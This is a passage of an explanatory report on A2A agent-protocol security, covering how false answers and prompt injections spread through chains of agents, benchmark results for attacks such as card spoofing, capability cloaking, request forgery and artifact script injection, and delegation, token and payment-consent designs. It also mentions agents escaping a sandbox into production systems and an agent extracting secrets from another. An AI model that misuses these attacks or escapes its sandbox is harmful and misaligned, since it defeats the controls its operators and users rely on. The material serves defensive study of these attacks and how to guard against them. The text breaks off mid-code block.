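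A2A also dropped the labels that mark a FIPA message as a statement, a request or a proposal. An A2A message is marked only with a role, which shows whether it came from the client or the remote agent. The receiving model has to infer from the text whether the message contains a fact, an offer or an instruction. Labels would have given ordinary code something to check before the model acted, although a dishonest agent could still have marked a lie as an "inform".

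### How one false answer travels along a chain

The client's software copies an artifact into the prompt of the planning agent's model, as it does with the text of agent cards. The model then writes a message to the next agent, whose software copies that message into the prompt of its own model.

In the contract example, clause 14 is subject to clause 22, which raises the notice period to 90 days. If the third firm's agent misreads clause 22 and reports that it changes nothing, the summarising agent writes "30 days' notice", and the planning agent asks a calendar agent to set a reminder for 30 days before the renewal date. The company sends its notice two months late and is bound for another year, even though every agent in the delegation chain reported its task completed and none of them lied.

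Information about the claim's source and certainty can also be lost as agents pass it along. The third firm's agent may have added that it was unsure about clause 22, but the summarising agent can drop that remark when it rewrites the answer. The planning agent then receives the statement without that caveat. Its encrypted connection and login show which firm delivered the statement, but not who first made it.

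An answer containing a prompt injection can travel the same way. The injection might change what the summarising agent does, or that agent might copy it into the artifact and expose the planning agent to it. In the notes to its sample code, A2A Project warns developers to treat messages, artifacts and even task statuses from outside agents as untrusted input. The protocol doesn't enforce this, so each developer has to act on the advice.

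### Agent-Canary-Mas: how often a bad step changes the outcome

A later agent may also catch the mistake. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens, comparing A2A with the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which has no central server, and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), in which a central server passes messages between agents. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, which makes BCS.

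The researchers wrote 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel, with 325 pairs for each protocol. Both tasks in a pair had the same goal, agents, tools and starting records. In one of them, a single agent misused something it was normally allowed to publish or send. It stole no passwords and broke into nothing. The misuse fell into five classes:

- identity, where the wrong agent gets a role in the task
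- capability, where an agent's description does not match what it does
- routing, where work or information goes to the wrong place
- content, where an agent's answer gains more authority than it should have
- validity, where an agent reuses something out of date or from another task

Each task involved 3 to 11 agents, all running on the same model. The researchers ran the whole set on each of MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, for 5,850 runs in total. They recorded whether the misuse worked at the step it targeted and whether it changed the outcome of the task. The table gives the range across the three models.

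| | Misuse worked at its first step | Of those cases, share that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, average of all classes | 97.6–99.9% | 82.8–85.5% |
| ANP, average of all classes | 87.3–91.6% | 62.8–81.4% |
| BCS, average of all classes | 72.2–90.5% | 82.0–97.0% |
| A2A, content only | 98.1–99.9% | 88.9–91.7% |
| ANP, content only | 89.1–97.3% | 7.1–19.4% |
| BCS, content only | 78.7–100.0% | 47.5–98.7% |

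The first column is a poor measure of harm. For the content class, it mostly shows that the bad answer arrived, and answers from legitimate agents nearly always arrive. Later agents on ANP stopped most of these bad answers from having any effect, while on A2A about nine in ten changed the outcome.

Routing on ANP and BCS had the opposite pattern. The misuse succeeded at its first step in only 48 to 67 per cent of cases, but when it did, later agents rarely corrected the misrouting, and the outcome changed at least 92 per cent of the time.

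Liu and colleagues found three ways that later agents kept a bad step from spreading. Some rechecked the claim against the task or asked for more evidence. Others refused to act without a signature or a token, although these prove where a message came from, not whether its sender is authorized to decide the matter. A few wrote and ran small scripts to test a suspicious address or result.

One of the study's cases shows what happens when no agent does this. A company has received a request to change the bank account into which it pays a supplier. The official record shows that nobody has yet verified the request by phone, so the payment agent should keep using the old account. Instead of checking that record, the coordinating agent asks a different service that describes itself as the place to look up such changes. The service replies that the change is verified and authorised. The payment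 agent correctly applies its usual rule to this false answer and prepares to pay into the new account.

In another case, an agent that was only supposed to advise returned an artifact with the address of the agent to contact next. The coordinating agent treated the advice as an order and sent a compliance check for a $50,000 transfer to that address. The transfer's status changed from "pending review" to "approved", whereas in the matching harmless task the transfer stayed with a human reviewer.

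The figures need some caution because the tasks were simulations and the same model ran the agents and judged many of the outcomes, so its judgments may repeat the agents' mistakes. Some percentages also don't fit the stated number of runs. With 50 identity pairs for each protocol and model, every completion rate should be a multiple of 2 per cent, but Liu and colleagues report 99.5 per cent for A2A with MiniMax-M3. Small differences between rows therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between A2A and ANP on content is far too large to dismiss for this reason.

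Finding the agent responsible afterwards was also difficult. Liu and colleagues gave a model the ordinary A2A records of each harmful run and asked it to name the culprit. The model scored 20 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. When it also had records linking each answer to the agent that used it, it scored 100.

### A2ASecBench: six attacks across the life of a task

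*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of attack on A2A's official sample system, adapted to travel, healthcare and finance. A host agent took requests from a user and passed them to three remote agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers then repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commonly used safety filter, between the user and the host.

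| Attack | Stage | What goes wrong | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | choosing an agent | false cards imitate a genuine one | 82–83% | not tested |
| Capability cloaking | choosing an agent | an agent does things its card omits | 100% | not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | managing tasks | many tasks wait for input that never comes | 100% | 85–91% |
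| Cycle overflow | managing tasks | agents pass work round in a circle | 100% | 66–73% |
| Agent-side request forgery | doing the work | a link leads an agent to fetch private data | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | returning the result | an artifact carries hidden code | 100% | 91–94% |

These percentages depend heavily on how Li and colleagues defined success. In the spoofing test, the model had to find one genuine card among ten imitations. Picking at random would fail 91 per cent of the time, so the models' 82 per cent failure rate was only slightly better than chance. A script injection counted as successful once an artifact containing a harmless test marker reached the client agent, whether or not any code then ran in a user's browser.

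*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) provides a useful three-level scale for such results: an attack can change a model's response, change what the agent decides to do, or cause a verifiable change in the outside system. The script injection figure shows only that nothing removed the marker, so it doesn't reach even the first level. In the cloaking test, Li and colleagues also scored the system on its normal work. With one deceptive agent present, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance.

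The last two attacks in the table depend on a non-malicious agent passing on harmful content. In request forgery, the host passes a user's harmful link to a remote agent, and in script injection, it passes a remote agent's harmful artifact to a user. The summarising firm's agent sits between the company and the third firm, so it could also pass on harmful content in either direction.

### Is the protocol, the model or the software at fault?

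A weakness belongs to the protocol if an agent can follow every rule and still cause harm. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) credits an earlier study, A2ABreak, with finding 11 such weaknesses in A2A. A2A has no check that a task marked "completed" was actually done, which is a weakness of this kind. Half-open flooding also stems partly from the protocol, because A2A's definition of "input required" sets no time limit on the wait.

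Other failures come from the software built around the protocol. A remote agent does not need to open every link it receives, and a careful developer would block links to private addresses. Ghumare explains that this block is already an A2A recommendation for notification addresses. Li and colleagues tested sample code that A2A Project publishes only as a demonstration, so their results of 100 per cent show how little protection the sample includes. A company that has secured its own system could do much better. The attacks also worked almost every time on ANP and on LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, wherever the researchers could try them, which suggests that the problem extends beyond A2A's rules.

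The model's contribution is clearest in Liu and colleagues' results, because they changed the model and kept the rest the same. A bad answer received over BCS changed the outcome in 98.7 per cent of cases with GLM-5.2 and 47.5 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra. Over A2A, switching between the same two models made almost no difference.

Changing the protocol made a larger difference. With GLM-5.2, bad answers changed the outcome in 91.7 per cent of cases on A2A and 7.1 per cent on ANP. The researchers had to write software to connect each protocol to their agents, and the way that software presents an answer to the model could explain much of the gap, so the results don't show that ANP's rules are that much safer. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest only that the later agents on ANP may have reinterpreted answers or asked for evidence before relying on them.

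### Defences and their measured effects

A company can start by checking the results it receives. If each summary must quote the clause it relies on, ordinary code can confirm that the quoted words appear in the contract. This would expose an invented clause but not a misreading of a real one. To check a notice period, the planning agent could ask a second agent to read clauses 14 and 22 in the original contract, without showing it the first answer. The second agent may still repeat the first one's error, since language models share many mistakes.

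Liu and colleagues tested a broader defence, which they call a guard. Before an agent chooses a partner, sends work or uses an answer, the guard checks whether the source has the authority for that use. Fixed rules handle the clear cases and a language model reviews the rest. The guard can allow the use, limit it, ask for new evidence or block it. One limit separates data from instructions, so an agent may read an answer but not treat it as permission to move money. The limits stay attached when the answer passes to the next agent.

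They tried the guard on the 195 finance pairs with MiniMax-M3:

| | Misuse worked at its first step | Of those cases, share that changed the outcome | Pairs in which both tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 90.9% → 48.2% | 72.2% → 20.1% | 99.4% → 96.4% |
| ANP | 91.3% → 64.3% | 53.5% → 46.5% | 100.0% → 96.5% |
| BCS | 76.0% → 48.8% | 70.9% → 27.1% | 100.0% → 92.5% |

Among the five classes on A2A, the guard worked best on bad answers. A rough estimate of how often such an answer both arrived and did harm, found by multiplying the two rates, fell from 83 per cent to 6 per cent, though it is based on only 15 pairs. On ANP, 93 per cent of bad answers still got through the first step, but none changed the outcome. An agent can therefore receive a false answer safely if the software around it limits what the answer can do.

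The guard's protection was uneven. On ANP, it halved the number of successful routing attacks, but every attack that still succeeded changed the outcome. The guard also stopped some legitimate work. For the capability class on BCS, the share of successful attacks that changed the outcome fell from 100 per cent to zero, but the share of pairs that finished fell from 100 to 77 per cent. Liu and colleagues did not measure the extra time or cost.

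General-purpose filters were less effective. Li and colleagues placed NeMo Guardrails between the user and the host, where it cut request forgery substantially, probably because links to internal addresses are easy to recognise, but barely affected script injection. They conclude that such filters don't track how a task moves between agents and states.

The study recommends that the host refuse links to internal addresses, remove active code from artifacts before forwarding them, cap the number of waiting tasks per customer, and stop work that keeps returning to the same agents. These are standard precautions on the web, but the study does not measure how well they work between agents.

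A company can also limit what its agents pass on. The planning agent could send the calendar agent a date and a clause number instead of the whole summary. This would leave very little room for an injected instruction, though the date could still be wrong.

To block the false answer about the supplier's bank account, the guard needs to be told which service is in charge of supplier records. Liu and colleagues wrote each agent's role and authority into the task in advance. But A2A messages have no standard field for this, so a company would have to draw up its own list and keep it current.

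## Whose authority the calling agent carries

When a company's planning agent sends a contract to an outside firm to be summarised, the firm should find out which software is calling, whom it acts for, and what that principal has allowed it to do. These are separate facts. For example, if a buyer in the company's purchasing team gave the agent the job, the firm can't learn anything about the buyer from the company's API key.

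| What the firm wants to know | What A2A conveys |
|---|---|
| Which software is calling | The account behind the login, if the firm's agent requires one |
| For whom it acts | Nothing in the standard message fields, though a login token may name a person |
| What the principal has allowed | At most the permissions in the token, which A2A does not define |

The gap follows from a design choice in A2A. Google's 2025 guide *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* states that A2A messages carry no user or client identity. The underlying web connection establishes identity instead.

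### What each kind of login shows

The client agent sends its credential with every request, usually in a web header. How much the credential reveals depends on its type:

| Login | What the client presents | What the remote agent's operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A secret string | Which account is calling |
| HTTP authentication | A password or a token | Which account is calling, plus anything written in the token |
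| OAuth 2.0, client credentials | A token the software obtained with its own secret | Which software is calling, but no person |
| OAuth 2.0, authorisation code or device code | A token issued after a person logged in and approved it | Usually the software, the person and the approved permissions |
| OpenID Connect | A login that includes a signed statement of who logged in | The person |
| Mutual TLS | A certificate | Which machine or organisation holds the private key |

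To identify the buyer to the summarising firm, the company would need the buyer to log in through a service the firm trusts, since the buyer probably has no account with the firm. An API key or client credentials are much easier to set up, but with either one, every employee's request looks the same to the firm.

OAuth tokens can also carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "create summaries". A scope shows what the firm lets this caller do on the firm's own system, but no scope at the firm can establish whether the company has allowed the planning agent to share this particular contract.

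### Why "must authenticate" allows agents without a login

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that a server "MUST authenticate every incoming request". Yet the card's login fields are optional.

The rest of the sentence removes most of the conflict by having the server authenticate requests against its own declared requirements. An operator that declares a login has to enforce it on every request, including status checks and cancellations, while one that declares none has nothing to enforce. Under a separate rule, servers are to reject requests with missing credentials. The specification does not say so explicitly, but this rule is compatible with open agents only if "missing" refers to credentials that the agent's card requires.

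Allowing calls without a login makes sense for an agent that provides something like a public weather forecast, but it is a poor fit for one that stores private tasks. The specification requires every server to check whether a caller may access a task, and without a login the server can't tell anonymous callers apart. The server could treat the task identifier as a secret, but then anyone who found the identifier in a log could read the result.

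### Each agent decides its own permissions

Once the calling agent has logged in, A2A leaves its permissions to the remote agent's operator, who may base them on the user, a role, a project, an organisation or anything else. However, under the protocol a server should give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist as for one the caller isn't allowed to see, so that outsiders can't discover tasks by guessing identifiers. A planning agent that gets "task not found" may therefore have lost its permission to see the task.

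An operator can also state on the card which login or scopes each skill needs, and Google's guide recommends using this to control access skill by skill. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity and discovery tools for agents, points out in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that an A2A request has no field for the skill, which makes this difficult in practice.

The remote agent therefore has to infer which skill is being requested from the text of the message. Suppose the summarising firm lets every customer order summaries but lets only some of them order amendments. A request to "summarise clause 14 and correct the notice period" asks for both. If a language model sorts the requests, access depends on how the model interprets a sentence. It is safer for ordinary code to check permission when the agent tries to change the document.

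Some operators use much coarser permissions. To subscribe to a task on Google Cloud's A2A service, a client needs one of two scopes, one of which covers Google Cloud services in general.

### How an agent asks for more authority during a task

Sometimes an agent discovers only halfway through a task that it lacks a permission. A2A has a state for this, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, which pauses the task while the client arranges access or a person's approval. Suppose that clause 22 depends on schedule 3, and that schedule 3 is in the company's document archive:

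1. The third firm's agent cannot open the archive. It moves its task to the authorisation-required state and attaches a message explaining what it needs.
2. The summarising agent is the client for that task, but it can't open the archive either. It moves its own task to the same state and writes its own explanation to the planning agent.
3. The planning agent asks the buyer, who approves.
4. The company's login service issues a token for the archive and sends it directly to the third firm's agent over an encrypted connection.
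5. The third firm's agent fetches schedule 3 and finishes its work, and the summarising agent then resumes.

The client can refuse the request or offer something narrower, such as one page of the schedule. Once the token arrives, the third firm's agent may continue without waiting for another message. The summarising agent could miss this unless it keeps following the task's updates.

Step 4 is the hard part in practice because the company has no relationship with the third firm. Its login service needs a way to recognise and reach that firm's agent, and A2A does not provide one. It would be simpler to send the token back down the chain, from the planning agent to the summarising agent to the third firm's agent. In Google's May 2025 specification, the client did supply new credentials in a follow-up message.

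Every agent along the way can then read the token. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The summarising firm, or an intruder who found the token in the firm's logs, could use it to open the archive. The current specification therefore recommends direct delivery. If two operators agree to pass credentials through the chain, the specification recommends tying each credential to the agent that asked for it and encrypting any sensitive contents so that only that agent can read them.

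A2A also does not define what the buyer has approved. The working draft of the specification, which AGNTCY quoted in August 2026, leaves the scope, duration and withdrawal of an approval to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension. Under the draft, an agent must not treat the pause as permission or assume that a credential covers later messages on the same task.

The buyer may therefore intend to share one schedule while the login service issues a token for the whole folder, valid for a week. The request may also lose detail before it reaches the buyer, because the agent that wants access writes the first explanation and the summarising agent writes another. The buyer might see only "the summary needs access to your archive". AGNTCY argues that the person deciding needs to see both the original job and the exact action requested. A developer would have to preserve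 both in each rewrite.

### Where the buyer's identity is lost

The chain in the contract example loses the buyer's identity at its first step outside the company:

| Call | Credential | What the receiver can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer to planning agent | The company's staff login | The buyer's name and role |
| Planning agent to summarising agent | The company's API key | The company, but not the buyer |
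| Summarising agent to third firm's agent | The summarising firm's API key | The summarising firm, but neither the company nor the buyer |

Even if every login in this chain is genuine, the third firm can't tell whether the clauses came from a buyer with the right to share them, a trainee who should not have had the contract, or the summarising firm acting on its own account.

Some of this loss is desirable. The third firm doesn't need the buyer's name, and passing it on would tell an outside supplier who in the company is working on which contract. The firm needs only proof that someone with the necessary authority allowed this use of these clauses, but A2A has no standard form for such a proof.

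### Eon's experience in production

Eon, a cloud data company, ran into the same gap when its engineers split up an assistant called Buzz. Rachel Neriya Schifter describes the split in Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, published on 26 August 2026. About twenty of Buzz's specialist agents run inside one service and need no protocol between them. Three kinds of agent had to run outside it: one that holds production credentials Buzz should not have, one that manages the company's data definitions on its own release schedule, and any agent that a customer has built and wants to connect.

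At Eon, teams and regions can define "active customer" differently, so the right answer can depend on who is asking. When one agent passes a question to another without the asker's identity, the second agent answers as a general service account. Its answer may be wrong for the person who asked, even though nothing has failed.

The engineers put the user's identity into A2A's context identifier, `context_id`, which they formatted as `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The remote agent extracts the user and session from it, then reads the data catalogue with that user's access token, so the user's normal restrictions apply.

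Schifter warns that this works because Eon runs both agents. Version 1.0 advises clients not to invent context identifiers unless they know how the server will process them. Using the method between companies would also be a security risk, because a name in `context_id` is only the client's claim. A server that trusted it without further proof would let any customer with a valid login impersonate someone else.

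The largest gap Eon found was in provenance, the record of where an answer came from. If an agent reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a colleague who later reads the number cannot check it from the text alone. At Eon, the colleague might ask the same question and correctly get a different number. Eon's engineers wrote an A2A extension, DataContext, to send provenance with the answer. But an outside agent that receives the extension's identifier has nowhere to look up what it means, so Eon would like a public registry of extensions.

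This is one company's experience with the older version 0.3, but the 1.0 message format also has no field for the requester. Eon would choose A2A again, mainly because customers can add agents without Eon changing its code. Other vendors have added their own ways to identify the requester. Aion, for example, documents an A2A extension with an optional field for the authenticated requester. An agent built for Eon's identifier would not be able to use Aion's field.

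### The confused deputy problem

Losing the asker's identity becomes dangerous when the agent in the middle has more permissions than the asker. An attacker may then need only a request that the agent will carry out, rather than a stolen password. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy described it in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

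The planning agent could make the same mistake. It works for several departments, so the company has let it read every contract in the archive. A trainee asks it to summarise a confidential settlement. The archive checks the planning agent's account, finds that it has permission and returns the document. The trainee receives a summary of a document the archive would have refused to show them.

Outsiders can exploit the planning agent too. The summarising firm's agent might reply that it needs the company's master agreement to interpret clause 22. The planning agent can fetch that agreement, so it may retrieve and send it. The firm's request could be honest or come from a prompt injection hidden in the contract. Either way, the archive receives a valid request from a trusted account.

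The summarising firm faces a similar risk with its own customers. Suppose it stores all their documents with the third firm under one account. If a customer asks about a competitor's document and the summarising agent passes the request on, the third firm's login check will succeed. Only the summarising firm can block the request, because only it knows which customer is asking.

In each of these cases, the service that holds the document needs to check the permissions of the person or company behind the request as well as those of the agent that sends the request. A stronger login would not help, because each account is genuine.

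### Permissions that can only shrink

One remedy is to have each agent pass on no more authority than it received. An agent's permission for a task is then the overlap between what the previous party gave it and what its own rules allow:

```text
permission for this task  =  permission passed on  ∩  agent's own permission
```

The trainee's request now fails, since the overlap between the trainee's permissions and the planning agent's does not include the settlement. For the buyer's contract, the limits might look like this:

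| Party | May read | May pass on | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 400 purchasing contracts | Any of them, to approved suppliers | – |
| Planning agent | Contract 17 | Contract 17, to the summarising firm | one day |
| Summarising agent | Contract 17 | Clause 22 and schedule 3 | two hours |
| Third firm's agent | Clause 22 and schedule 3 | Nothing | ten minutes |

An intruder who takes over the third firm's agent can use its token to read only two passages, and only for ten minutes, whereas a copy of the planning agent's normal credential would let the intruder read the whole archive.

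The archive has to enforce the limits in ordinary code, because a language model that has read "do not open other contracts" may still follow an injected instruction to open one. Once the summarising agent has the full contract, no token can prevent it from copying clause 9 into a message. The planning agent therefore has to limit what it sends as well as what others can fetch.

Narrow permissions also cause more interruptions. The buyer cannot know in advance that clause 22 depends on schedule 3, so the agents have to stop and ask. If they ask too often, the buyer may start approving requests without reading them.

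AGNTCY already offers part of this. An administrator can allow or forbid each tool by name, such as `gmail_find_email`, or require a person's approval for it. The software applies the rule at each call, so a change can take effect immediately. But these standing permissions belong to the agent and are the same for every task.

AGNTCY proposes bringing such rules to A2A through an extension in which the client declares the skill, actions and resources it intends to use. A dishonest client could declare anything, so the declaration can only narrow what the client was already allowed to do. If a request to the summarising agent declares "read clause 22" but its text asks for the whole contract, the agent should refuse or pause for authorisation. Nobody has registered this extension yet.

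AGNTCY supports its case with an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents escaped their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The example fits the argument only partly, because the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, not just through overly broad permissions. Narrower permissions could still have limited what they could do after escaping.

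### Carrying the buyer's authority in a token

OAuth already supports acting on someone's behalf through token exchange, standardized in 2020 as RFC 8693. An agent presents a user's token to a login service and receives a new one for the next step. The new token can name both the user and the agent, so the next service can distinguish an agent acting for the user from the user.

AGNTCY has published a sample of what such a token could contain for an A2A task. This is the same idea applied to the contract:

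```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "buyer@company.example",
  "exp": 1796482800,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-the-agent's-key" },
  "act": {
    "sub": "third-firm-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "summarising-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
    }
  },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "task-5120" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agentic_task",
    "actions": ["read"],
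    "locations": ["https://archive.company.example"],
    "datatypes": ["contract-17:schedule-3"]
  }]
}
```

The `sub` field at the top names the buyer, whose authority the token carries. The outermost `act` names the agent now using it, and the nested entries list the earlier agents. The `cnf` field ties the token to a private key held by the third firm's agent, so a copy is useless to anyone without that key. The last part restricts the token to reading one schedule, and `exp` sets when the token expires.

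The archive could now check that the buyer may read schedule 3 and that the buyer's permission covers this agent and this task. The archive would also find out that the third firm is involved, which the summarising firm may dislike because this reveals one of its suppliers.

Under RFC 8693, a service must base its decision on the user and the current agent, and treat the list of earlier agents as information only. Token exchange also does not require permissions to narrow with each exchange, because the login service's own policy decides what the new token allows. A company that wants permissions to narrow has to configure its login service to refuse anything broader.

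AGNTCY does not issue tokens like this one yet. In its example, an on-call engineer asks an agent to fix a slow checkout, and a second agent proposes restarting the payment service. Five of the nine steps from request to repair work with current tools. The other four need the extension that names the operation, a link between the engineer's approval and A2A's paused task, and an agreed format for the resulting token.

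Registration is another problem when agents work between companies. With OAuth, someone normally has to register each agent with each partner's login service and exchange a secret, so five agents and twenty partners need 100 registrations. A proposed OAuth standard, Client ID Metadata Documents, would let an agent identify itself with a web address where the partner can find its details and public keys. That would establish which software is calling, but the partner would still have to decide whether to trust the company's claim about what the buyer has allowed.

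### Asking for consent before sharing data

All of this assumes that the buyer wanted to share the data. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) criticises A2A for having no built-in way to ask users whether they do. In its example, an agent booking a holiday needs to know when its user is free, but it gets the whole calendar, including medical appointments, and a payment token that stays valid for hours or days.

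The researchers identify six weaknesses: long-lived tokens, no requirement for strong authentication, scopes that are too broad, no request for consent, agents receiving more data than they need, and the risk of telling an agent anything confidential at all. They propose seven changes:

- tokens for sensitive actions that last from 30 seconds to 5 minutes
- a second check of the user's identity, such as a text-message code or a fingerprint
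- scopes as narrow as "calendar availability only"
- a consent field that states what data the agent will share, why and with whom
- direct transfer of sensitive data between the user and the service that needs it
- one approval for a group of related actions
- support for payment rules, which matters most when agents buy things

In the contract example, the planning agent would ask the buyer something like "I will send contract 17 to the summarising firm. Approve?" The task would wait in a new state, `USER_CONSENT_REQUIRED`, until the buyer answered. A2A has not adopted this state. Its existing authorisation-required state can also pause a task for a person's approval, but the client may pass the request to another agent or service, so the task can resume without a person having agreed.

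Direct transfer offers the most protection, because an agent can't leak what it never received. To illustrate this, Louck and colleagues built one agent instructed to keep information secret and another instructed to extract it. The second agent succeeded without advanced techniques. They do not report how often it worked or which models they used, so the test shows only that instructions alone can fail. Direct transfer doesn't help when the agent's job is to read the data. The summarising agent needs the contract, though it could do without the names and prices in it.

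Some of the other changes conflict with the way A2A works. A five-minute token suits a single payment, but an A2A task may wait days for an answer, so the agent would have to keep requesting new tokens. Approving actions as a group reduces interruptions but lets the agent do more after a single approval. Louck and colleagues support their proposals with earlier research and do not measure them on a working system.

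### Internet drafts on delegation

Several groups are trying to standardise the missing parts through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the web's technical standards. Most of the proposals are internet drafts, working documents that lapse after six months unless someone renews them. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF does not endorse it by posting it on its website. A draft is further along once an IETF working group has adopted it.

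*A2A Requirements in Enterprise* (Zhang, 2025) lists what large companies would need from A2A, including permissions that vary with the task and the sensitivity of the data, but does not design a mechanism. IETF's *Contextual Agent Authorization Mesh (CAAM)* (2026) places a separate program beside each agent to check its permissions after discovery, before it calls a tool or delegates work. Because this program is not part of the model, an injected instruction would not directly change its rules.

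IETF's *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026) would add an A2A extension that wraps each message in a signed envelope with a purpose and an expiry date. The company could mark the contract "for summary only", and the recipient's software would have to follow rules for handling it. But a firm that can read the contract can also copy it, so the company would still depend on the firm running that software honestly.

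*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) focuses on agents that create other agents. Certificates would record each link in the chain of creation, and work between organisations would need explicit authorisation. The OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol, another IETF draft, separates an agent's identity from its permissions and from whether others should trust it. It bases trust on a score that the agent cannot report for itself.

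| Draft | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction Tokens | A fixed record of a chain of calls within one trust domain | OAuth working group draft |
| Client ID Metadata Documents | Identification by web address, without prior registration | OAuth working group draft |
| Cross-Domain AuthZ Information Sharing for Agents | A way to send permission details between organisations | Draft in progress |
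| Zhang | Requirements for finer permissions and activity logs | Individual draft, expired 1 June 2026 |
| *Contextual Agent Authorization Mesh* | A permission check outside the agent | February 2026 version, lapsed by early September unless renewed |
| *Confidential Agent Messaging* | Signed messages with a purpose and an expiry date | Individual draft, August 2026 |
| OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol | A portable credential and a trust score | Individual draft, first version |
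| Trujillo | Certificates for chains of agents | Individual draft, expires 8 March 2027 |

The drafts overlap, and two companies that adopt different ones may be unable to check each other's permissions. The working group drafts are safer to build on, but neither defines what a buyer's approval of an A2A task covers.

Outside the IETF, DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes an A2A extension for verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a recipient can check for itself. When a task pauses for authorisation, the summarising firm could ask for a credential showing that the buyer may share purchasing contracts. The firm would then have evidence from the company itself instead of relying on the planning agent's claim. It would still need to know which office in the company may issue such a credential.

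## Proving a person's consent when agents pay

The summarising firm can work on a contract without proof that anyone at the company approved sending it. But suppose the firm charges $199 per contract and the planning agent pays with the buyer's company card. If the buyer later denies having agreed, the firm has already done the work and charged the card, so somebody has to bear the loss. The firm and the bank therefore need evidence of consent, which an A2A task doesn't provide.

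Ordinary online shopping assumes that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, and that click is the evidence of consent. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, this assumption fails when an agent does the buying. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard launched by Google in September 2025, gives sellers and payment companies signed proof of what a person authorised. It can run as an extension of A2A. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent makes while the person is away and replaced the "intent" and "cart" mandates that older guides describe.

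### Who signs and who checks

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company may play several of them. In the contract example, the planning agent is the shopping agent and the summarising firm is the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the buyer's card details. The merchant's payment processor collects the money. The trusted surface is the screen on which the buyer reads and approves the purchase.

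AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every check on a mandate must run in ordinary code. A mandate is a signed record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy. There are two kinds, one for the goods and one for the money:

| Document | Who signs it | What it contains | Who checks it |
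|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | Items, price and terms | Merchant, against the mandate |
| Checkout mandate | The person, or the agent if the person is away | The signed checkout and its hash | Merchant |
| Payment mandate | The person, or the agent if the person is away | Amount, payee, card and the same hash | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Open mandates, for buying later | The person | Limits on the purchase, and the agent's public key | The same parties, alongside the agent's mandates |

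The hash is a short fingerprint of the signed checkout. Because both mandates carry it, nobody can attach the buyer's payment approval to a different order. The split also protects privacy, since the credential provider needs the amount and the payee but not the list of items.

"The person" in the table may be a company, because AP2 allows two ways to sign. In one, the buyer signs with a digital credential from an issuer the merchant trusts, such as a bank. In the other, the company that provides the shopping agent signs with its own key after getting the buyer's approval through its trusted surface. The second way is simpler to set up, but the merchant has to trust each agent provider. If the buyer disputes the purchase, the evidence of consent comes from the company whose software may have been at fault.

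### When the buyer is present

AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the steps, which look like this for the contract:

1. The planning agent chooses a service, and the summarising firm signs a checkout.
2. The agent picks one of the buyer's cards and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the buyer, who approves, for example with a fingerprint. The surface then has them signed.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
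5. The firm compares the checkout mandate with its own signed checkout. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same checkout.
6. The firm and the processor return signed receipts.

The buyer has approved an exact price from a named seller, so the agent has little left to decide. AP2's designers accept that an ordinary web checkout could often replace this flow. Mandates matter more when nobody is present to review the final price.

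### When the agent buys later

Suppose the supplier will send the contract tomorrow, and the buyer wants the planning agent to order a summary as soon as it arrives. The buyer will pay up to $200 and accepts either of two firms. The agent drafts these limits as open mandates, and the buyer approves them on the trusted surface. This is the open payment mandate, slightly simplified:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
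  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 20000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": [
        { "id": "m1", "name": "Example Clauses Ltd" },
        { "id": "m2", "name": "Sample Summaries Ltd" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the open checkout mandate" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the planning agent's public key" },
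  "iat": 1796482800,
  "exp": 1796569200
}
```

The limit is in cents, and the mandate expires after 24 hours. An open checkout mandate goes with it and lists the acceptable item (one contract summary) and the same two firms. As in the delegation token for the archive, the `cnf` field ties the mandate to one agent's key, here the planning agent's.

The next day, Example Clauses offers the summary for $199 and Sample Summaries offers it for $229. The agent gets a signed checkout from the firm it chooses, then signs closed mandates for that exact purchase with its own key. It sends them together with the buyer's open mandates. The credential provider compares the amount with the limit:

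```text
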